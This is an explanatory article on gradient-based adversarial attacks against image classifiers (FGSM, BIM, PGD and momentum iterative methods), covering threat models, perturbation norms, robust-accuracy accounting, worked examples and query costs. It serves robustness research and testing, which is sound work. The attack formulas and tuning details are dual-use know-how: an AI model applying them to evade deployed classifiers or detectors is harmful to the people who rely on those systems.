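# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and momentum variants compared

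## Adversarial perturbations, gradients and the perturbation budget

Gradient-based adversarial attacks are methods for finding small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. They compute how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input, then change the input to increase the error. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. The basic family consists of four closely related methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps, and the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) steps along an accumulated sum of past gradients.

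The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies all of these attacks as "evasion attacks". In its current taxonomy, set out by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained model, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training itself. Evasion is older than deep learning, and Vassilev and colleagues trace it back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups with independently applying gradient optimisation to the problem in 2013.

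Such attacks are studied for security, but they are also useful for testing systems that no one is trying to attack. An attack searches for failures directly, whereas random testing can miss rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

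### From pixels to gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The network receives an image as a list of numbers, which for a colour picture are the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. It runs these numbers through layers of arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) come from training, and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

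A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose a three-class model gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{true}} = -\log 0.67 \approx 0.41$$

Suppose a small change to the image swaps the first two logits. The probability of the true class drops to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.41, and the network misclassifies the image.

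The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each adjustable number. In training, those numbers are the network's weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them slightly to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can compute either gradient, so an attacker doesn't need a separate method.

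If an image has three grey pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2.0, 0.1), then raising the first pixel by 0.01 should add about 0.005 to the loss. Lowering the second by the same amount should add 0.02, and raising the third should add only 0.001. Changing all three at once adds roughly 0.026. These are linear estimates, which are less accurate for larger changes, and this largely explains the difference between one-step and many-step attacks. The direction of the change matters a great deal. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, note that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than randomly perturbed images, even when the random noise is much larger.

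### The attacker's problem

NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". Image researchers nearly always add that the modification is deliberate and small. Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which a changed input x′ is adversarial if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. This definition relies on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows, so the correct label stays the same.

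Writing δ for the perturbation, θ for the weights and y for the true label, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates an attack as maximising the loss over a set of allowed perturbations. One constraint limits the size of the perturbation, measured by a norm, and another keeps every value in the image within the valid range. On the 0–255 scale with a budget of 8, a pixel at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, but a pixel at 250 only from 242 to 255.

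Attackers maximise the loss as a proxy for causing a wrong prediction. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. A loss above log 10 (about 2.30) means that the true class has less than a tenth, so some other class must be ahead. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably and still fail. The term "adversarial" is used loosely here, and Kurakin and colleagues apply it to every image their methods generate, whether or not it fools the model.

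*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats attacking as a trade-off between the loss and the size of the perturbation, and sorts attacks by which of the two they constrain. Fixed-budget attacks, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, search for the worst error within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, have no ε and search for the smallest perturbation that causes any error.

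Results for fixed-budget attacks are reported as a success rate and those for minimum-norm attacks typically as a median distance, but one kind of result can be converted to the other. If a minimum-norm attack finds an error at distance 0.02 for some image, that image counts as a success at every budget from 0.02 up. In the other direction, a tester can rerun a fixed-budget attack at different values of ε to search for the smallest one that works, though this takes more computation.

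### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The perturbation budget and the norm describe the attacker's capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The targeted attacker therefore lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Kurakin and colleagues tried targeted attacks because ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They aimed for the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The untargeted task is easier in theory, but Carlini and colleagues warn that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors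 that a single untargeted run misses.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. A gradient-based attack requires only enough access to compute the model's gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's gradients builds adversarial examples on an accessible substitute model and feeds them to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. A "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

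Carlini and colleagues justify white-box testing with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, the principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. That implication holds for the best possible white-box attack, but a particular white-box attack can fail where an example transferred from another model succeeds. Such a failure is one of the standard warning signs of a faulty test.

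Real attackers may not use gradients or keep to a perturbation budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-limited perturbations are a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that a network that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

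Text has no direct equivalent of these perturbations, because words are discrete and no word lies 1/255 of a step away from another.

### Norms and pixel scales

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here are three ways to perturb an image whose three grey pixels have the values 100, 150 and 200.

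| Perturbation | New image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0) | (104, 147, 200) | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | (104, 154, 204) | 4 | 6.9 |
| (0, −5, 0) | (100, 145, 200) | 5 | 5 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows the first two perturbations but not the third, while an ℓ2 budget of 5 allows the first and third but not the second. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel a little, and an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels.

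The gap between the norms is much wider in real images. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for this dataset. This perturbation therefore meets the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 budget, even though the ℓ2 figure is about sixteen times as large.

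Pixel scale causes a duller kind of confusion, and probably a more frequent one. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, whereas most attack code expects values from 0 to 1. Converting an ℓ∞ budget means dividing by 255:

| Budget on the 0–255 scale | Budget on the 0–1 scale | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | smallest step an 8-bit image can store |
| 4 | 0.016 | RobustBench, ImageNet |
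| 8 | 0.031 | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 |
| 16 | 0.063 | upper limit in the photo experiments of Kurakin and colleagues |
| 76.5 | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST (handwritten digits) |

Mądry and colleagues use both the 0–1 and 0–255 scales in one paper, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. On a common scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. The values in the original FGSM paper are even harder to compare. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports ε = 0.25 for MNIST on the 0–1 scale, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images that had been rescaled in preprocessing, and 0.007 for an ImageNet model. According to the paper, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That step is about 0.004 on the 0–1 scale, so the model's inputs must have covered a range nearly two units wide.

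Mistakes of this kind can produce a false result without any error message. If a tester passes ε = 0.031 to code that works on the 0–255 scale, no pixel can change by more than 0.031 of a brightness level. The attack will fail on almost every image, and the model will look highly robust. If the tester instead passes ε = 8 to code that works on the 0–1 scale, the budget exceeds the whole range of pixel values, so the attacker can replace the image with any other.

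A perturbation budget is too large to be meaningful if it lets an attacker shift every value by 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. The attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Its experiments had used only FGSM, and the figure reflected the weakness of that attack.

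### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack causes an error using a perturbation within the budget. The table below shows both measures for ten invented images. The tester runs the attack from one random starting point, runs it again from another (a restart), and keeps the more effective attack for each image.

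| Image | Correct before attack | Correct after run 1 | Correct after run 2 | Correct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

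Clean accuracy, before any attack, is 80%. Each run alone leaves four of the ten images correctly classified, but the runs don't succeed on exactly the same images, and only three are classified correctly after both. The measured robust accuracy is therefore 30%. Averaging the two runs would have given 40%.

The success rate depends on how the tester treats images 9 and 10, which the model got wrong before the attack. If the tester leaves them out, the attack succeeded on 5 of 8 images, or 62.5%. If the tester keeps them in the total but counts only new errors as successes, the rate is 50%. Cinà and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, count them as successes needing no perturbation, which gives 70% and makes the success rate equal to one minus the robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues mention another convention, under which an attack succeeds if the model classifies the perturbed image differently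 from the original. Pushing image 9 into its correct class would then count as a success.

Any of these may be defensible, but mixing them can reverse a comparison. If a second model classifies only five of the ten images correctly and an attack fools it on three of those, the attack's success rate excluding initial errors is 60%, which makes this model look slightly more robust than the first. Its robust accuracy, however, is 20%, which is clearly worse. Robust accuracy always counts initial errors against the model because an unchanged image is itself within the budget.

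Even a correctly computed robust accuracy of 30% is only an upper estimate, because a third run or a better attack might fool image 6. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, and NP-hard under norm limits even for single-layer networks. The figure also applies to only one budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues stress in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that an attack can do well at one ε and poorly at another, which is why many researchers plot robust accuracy over a range of budgets.

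Restarts require more computation, which is measured in queries. A query is one forward pass through the model, which produces the logits, or one backward pass, which produces the gradient. A typical attack step uses one of each, so FGSM uses two queries per image, and *AttackBench*'s limit of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 steps. Fifty steps of PGD use 100 queries, or 1,000 with ten random starts. Carlini and colleagues say earlier work found ten starts effective. (NIST uses "query" differently, for an input submitted to a model to read its prediction.) Restarts help only if the attack involves randomness. FGSM and BIM begin at the original image, so a second run on a deterministic model repeats the first.

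## Theory: how the four attacks work and what separates them

Nobody knows how to solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network with a practical amount of computation, because the loss can rise and fall in complicated ways as the pixels change. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, which makes the problem easy to solve. BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM also use a linear approximation but recompute it after every small step. These three differ in where they start and whether they combine the current gradient with earlier ones.

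### FGSM solves a simplified problem exactly

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term on the right is constant, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

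$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Under the linear estimate, the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. No other perturbation within the limit gives a larger predicted rise. The perturbation is still optimal when pixels must stay in a valid range, because a pixel that would leave the range is set to the nearest end, which is the best allowed value for that pixel.

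Taking only the sign of the gradient changes a pixel with a tiny gradient as much as one with a huge gradient. This works under an ℓ∞ limit because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much another can change, so the attacker has no reason to change any pixel by less than the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation is then εg/‖g‖₂, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls the fast gradient method, without "sign". With the gradient (0.5, −2.0, 0.1) from the earlier three-pixel example, changing every pixel by 0.01 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.017 and a predicted gain of 0.026. An ℓ2 attack of the same length concentrates nearly all of the change on the second pixel and has a predicted gain of 0.036.

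The targeted version of each attack uses the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, and a neural network performs many such sums. If the attacker sets the perturbation to ε sign(w), every pixel pushes the sum the same way. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, the sum changes by

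$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is ε for any input size n, but its effect on the sum grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the sum changes by about 9.6.

Random noise of the same size does far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by ε at random and all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.17 in this case, which is 55 times smaller than the adversarial change. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the adversarial effect to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to a faint signal aligned with its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

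In one case the linear estimate is no approximation at all. Logistic regression is a two-class model that passes w·x + b through a function rising smoothly from 0 to 1 and treats the result as a probability. With the labels written as y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This depends on the image only through the weighted sum, and it always rises as the sum moves towards the wrong class. The perturbation that shifts the sum furthest therefore also produces the highest loss, and FGSM finds it. The attack succeeds on a correctly classified image when

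$$\varepsilon > \frac{y\,(w\cdot x+b)}{\|w\|_1}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the unmodified digits and on 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. Since FGSM is optimal here, no other attack within the same ℓ∞ limit could have caused more errors, and the remaining 1% is the model's true robust accuracy at that ε. Attacks on deep networks almost never determine robust accuracy exactly. Even for a linear model with ten classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of all the classes at once.

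### The dispute over the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Earlier work had suggested that the networks' strong non-linearity produces adversarial examples in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues countered that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. One such part is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The main evidence for the linearity explanation was the success of a one-step linear attack on deep networks.

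Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original sum w·x also grows with the number of pixels if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the perturbation's effect relative to the sum stays constant. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.6 and 31 respectively. That is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

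They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. By the formula above, an attacker needs a budget of 2,500/5,000, or 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey, so a person couldn't name the class either.

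This objection seems right that a linear model's vulnerability depends on the ratio in the formula, not the number of pixels. The εmn argument still explains why a coordinated change has so much more effect than noise. In Tanay and Griffin's geometric explanation, natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well on that sheet while tilting so that it lies close to the sheet almost everywhere. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary.

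*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives mathematical support for the linear view. It considers networks with random, untrained weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output and its gradient both have a size of around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along or against the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. For d = 3,072, the input's length is about 55, so the step is very short by comparison. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Both results concern untrained networks and steps along the gradient itself, measured in ℓ2.

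Measurements on trained networks suggest the opposite. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its output is exactly linear within each of many small regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a method for finding every such region along a line between two images. They drew lines from test images to their FGSM versions and to randomly perturbed versions at the same distance, then counted the regions per unit of length. In one set of tests on an ordinarily trained network, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

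Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how much the gradient changed along the line, since crossing many regions would matter little if the slope were nearly the same in all of them. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. The line also crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames vulnerability on too much linearity. They concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. That conclusion is well supported for the networks they tested, but FGSM can still work because it needs only the signs of the gradient, and enough of these can remain correct even when the gradient's size changes a great deal.

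Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small interferences, much as in the εmn argument but across features inside the network instead of pixels. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, more superposition went with greater vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced both. For a real image classifier, they showed only that more robust versions had less superposition by an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, and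 suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop unreliable features, so it has fewer to represent in the same dimensions.

### BIM recomputes the gradient

If the gradient changes along the way, an obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and continue. Kurakin and colleagues start from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeat

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

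where α is the step size. The clipping rule treats each pixel value separately:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\big\{255,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}$$

With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 and has reached 109 goes back to 108. The rule always uses the original value, so ε limits the change over the whole run, not in each step.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. A pixel that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach the edge. Each step in the wrong direction adds two to that total, because a later step has to undo it. At ε = 8, a pixel can therefore take one wrong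 step and still reach the edge.

Dong and colleagues, like many later researchers, call the method I-FGSM and often set α to ε/K, where K is the number of steps. A pixel then can't move further than ε in total, so clipping to the budget is unnecessary. However, a pixel that takes even one step away from an edge of the budget can no longer reach that edge. Two papers may therefore report the same attack with ten steps and the same budget, even though one paper's version could reach images that the other's could not.

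### PGD adds a random start

Projected gradient descent has almost the same formula:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is a projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The attack is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. The formula printed by Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at x, with no step number. Read literally, it would repeat the FGSM direction at every step, so the gradient must be taken at the current image, x_t.

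Under an ℓ∞ limit, the allowed region is a box, and clipping each coordinate gives the nearest point in it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) confirms that BIM's clipping and PGD's projection are the same operation. Under other norms, projection differs from coordinate-wise clipping. For instance, the perturbation (3, 4) has ℓ2 length 5, so projection onto an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 halves it to (1.5, 2).

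In practice, PGD differs from BIM by starting at a random point in the allowed region, which makes restarts possible. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST with ε = 0.3, and seven steps of 2 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. A random start can put a pixel at one edge of the region when the attack needs it at the other, 2ε away. On CIFAR-10 that distance is 16, and seven steps of 2 cover only 14, but the 20-step runs that Mądry and colleagues used as their hardest CIFAR-10 test cover 40. On MNIST, 40 steps cover 0.4 of a possible 0.6, but most pixels there are close to pure black or white, so the valid range leaves them only about 0.3 to cross.

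Restarts are worthwhile if different starting points lead to different local maxima, which are points where no small allowed change raises the loss further. To see how much these maxima vary, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, yet their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, but acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated higher ones.

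PGD also differs from the textbook method of the same name. The textbook version moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, so its steps shrink as it approaches a maximum inside the allowed region. PGD moves each pixel by α·sign(gᵢ). Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, Tao, Long and colleagues describe PGD as the textbook method with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. That step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so the pixel keeps moving by the full α. For example, if the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.1, and the attack starts at the original value and takes steps of 0.25, the change alternates between 0.25 and 0 and never settles.

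Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attribute the instability of sign-based attacks partly to these constant steps. They prove that a momentum attack whose steps shrink over time approaches the maximum, assuming the loss has a single smooth peak within the allowed region. Constant steps do no harm where a pixel's best value is at the edge of the budget, because clipping holds the pixel there.

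### MI-FGSM remembers earlier gradients

BIM and PGD discard each gradient after using it. Dong and colleagues keep a running sum and step along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The sum starts at zero, the image starts unperturbed, and α = ε/K. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 1, they keep their full weight. With μ = 0.5, each gradient's weight halves at every further step. With μ = 0, only the current gradient is used, and the method becomes I-FGSM.

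Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm makes the absolute values of its components add up to 1. Dong and colleagues do this because gradients from different steps vary widely in scale, and a single large one could dominate the sum. They note that any norm would work. Without momentum, the division would have no effect, because the step uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change them.

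Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel is 0.5, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.4 over four steps. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. Momentum with μ = 1 follows the running sum, which is 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the pixel moves up four times. This helps if the alternation is noise around an upward trend, but does harm if the gradient has really reversed, because the sum takes time to change sign. Dong and colleagues introduced momentum mainly to make adversarial examples transfer better between models.

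### Turning one attack into another

Under an ℓ∞ limit, all four attacks can be written as one procedure that adds the normalised gradient to a decayed sum of earlier gradients, takes a step along the sign of that sum, and clips the result.

| Attack | Starting point | Steps | Step size α | Decay factor μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | original image | 1 | ε | no effect |
| BIM (I-FGSM) | original image | several | less than ε | 0 |
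| PGD | random point in the box | several | less than ε | 0 |
| MI-FGSM | original image | several | usually ε/K | above 0 |

PGD without its random start is BIM. BIM and MI-FGSM both reduce to FGSM when they take a single step of size ε, because MI-FGSM then has no earlier gradients to add. A tester can also combine a random start with momentum, though the combination has no settled name.

Software libraries use the names inconsistently. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, implements BIM as PGD without a random start. Yet its documentation gives projection at every iteration as the main difference between them, just after describing a BIM that does the same. It also uses "FGSM" for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions, which don't take a sign. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*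 (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which describes another widely used library, lists PGD as "MadryEtAl", with a random start that the user can switch off. Its printed formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function. Because an attack's name doesn't reliably show what a tester ran, a report needs to give the norm, budget, step size, number of steps, starting point and number of restarts.

### A worked example with two pixels

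Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss is

$$L(a,b) = 3a + b - 4ab$$

This function is invented and is not a cross-entropy loss, but its product term makes the best direction for one pixel depend on the other pixel's value, as in a real network. Its gradient is (3 − 4b, 1 − 4a). At the original image, (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (3, 1).

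Both signs are positive, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves the input to (1, 1). The linear estimate of the loss there is 4, but the actual loss is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, the same as at the starting point.

The next table follows BIM and MI-FGSM from the same starting point, with steps of 0.25 and μ = 1 for the momentum attack.

| Step | BIM position | BIM loss | MI-FGSM position | MI-FGSM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
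| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | 2.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.75 |
| 4 | (1, −0.25) | 3.75 | (1, 0) | 3 |

After one step, the gradient is (2, 0), so BIM leaves b unchanged. Once a has passed 0.25, the gradient for b is negative, and BIM starts to lower b. MI-FGSM still has 0.25 in its running sum for b from the first step, so it raises b again at step 2 and starts lowering it only at step 3, when a normalised gradient of −0.5 brings the sum down to −0.25. By step 4, this delay leaves its loss 0.75 lower than BIM's. Momentum is a handicap on this function because it smooths over a real reversal in the gradient.

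If both attacks continue with steps of 0.25 and clip a at 1, BIM reaches (1, −1) at step 7 and MI-FGSM at step 8. The loss there is 6, the highest possible within the limits. Taking more steps works here only because the step size stays the same. If BIM used the ε/K rule, the early rise would use up part of b's limited movement, so b could never get as low as −0.5 and the loss would stay below 4.5 however many steps the attack took.

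Now suppose PGD starts at the random point (−0.5, 0.9). The gradient there is (−0.6, 3), so a falls and b rises. The first step leads to (−0.75, 1) after clipping, and the second to (−1, 1), where the loss is 2. The gradient there is (−1, 5), which pushes both pixels against their limits, so every later step leaves the image unchanged. Another corner of the box has three times the loss. If the model made an error only when the loss exceeded 2.5, this run would not find an error and the image would count as robust, while four steps of BIM would find one.

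A second random start would probably have found one too. With very small steps, PGD ends at the poor corner whenever b starts more than 0.5 above a, which is true of 28% of the square. Two independent starts both fail about 8% of the time, and five all fail about 0.2%. Mądry and colleagues found similar losses across 100,000 starts, which suggests that the networks they tested seldom had such unequal peaks.

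### Counting queries

At two queries per step, an attack with K steps per run and R runs from different starting points has a cost per image of

$$Q = 2KR$$

Checking the finished image adds one forward pass per run. A random start and momentum add no queries, though momentum requires storing one extra array the size of the image.

| Attack and setting | Steps K | Runs R | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
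| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 8 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| MI-FGSM with ten steps | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 100 | 20 | 4,000 |

The last attack takes 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM. A tester can sometimes get a better result with the same number of queries by keeping the best image found during the run. Cinà and colleagues point out that many implementations return only the final image, and an attack with constant steps may have passed a better one earlier.

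### How the budget changes the comparison

The linear estimate predicts a gain proportional to ε, while the error caused by curvature grows roughly with ε². One step should therefore do nearly as well as many when ε is small, but worse as ε grows. Replacing the limit of 1 in the two-pixel example with a variable ε shows this.

| Limit ε | Gain predicted by the linear estimate | Loss after FGSM | Highest possible loss |
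|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Up to ε = 0.25, FGSM finds the best perturbation with two queries, so further steps don't help. Above that, the best corner changes, and an attack has to recompute the gradient to find it. Restarts become useful only above 0.75, where an attack can first get stuck at the poor corner in the upper left. FGSM can even do worse as ε grows, because it always moves every pixel by the full amount. The highest possible loss never falls as ε grows, since any perturbation allowed under a smaller ε is also allowed under a larger one.

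The thresholds for a real network have to be found by experiment, and they probably differ from image to image. Mądry and colleagues observed that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those of PGD. Testers can't predict from theory whether momentum will smooth out noise or delay a necessary turn, or how many restarts are enough. They also can't tell from theory what a failed attack means, because a run stuck at a poor local maximum stops improving just as it would at the global maximum.

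## Experiments with full access to the model: strength and cost

The earliest white-box tests showed that a single gradient step fools most undefended models on most images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three such classifiers with FGSM, using two queries per image.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
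| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

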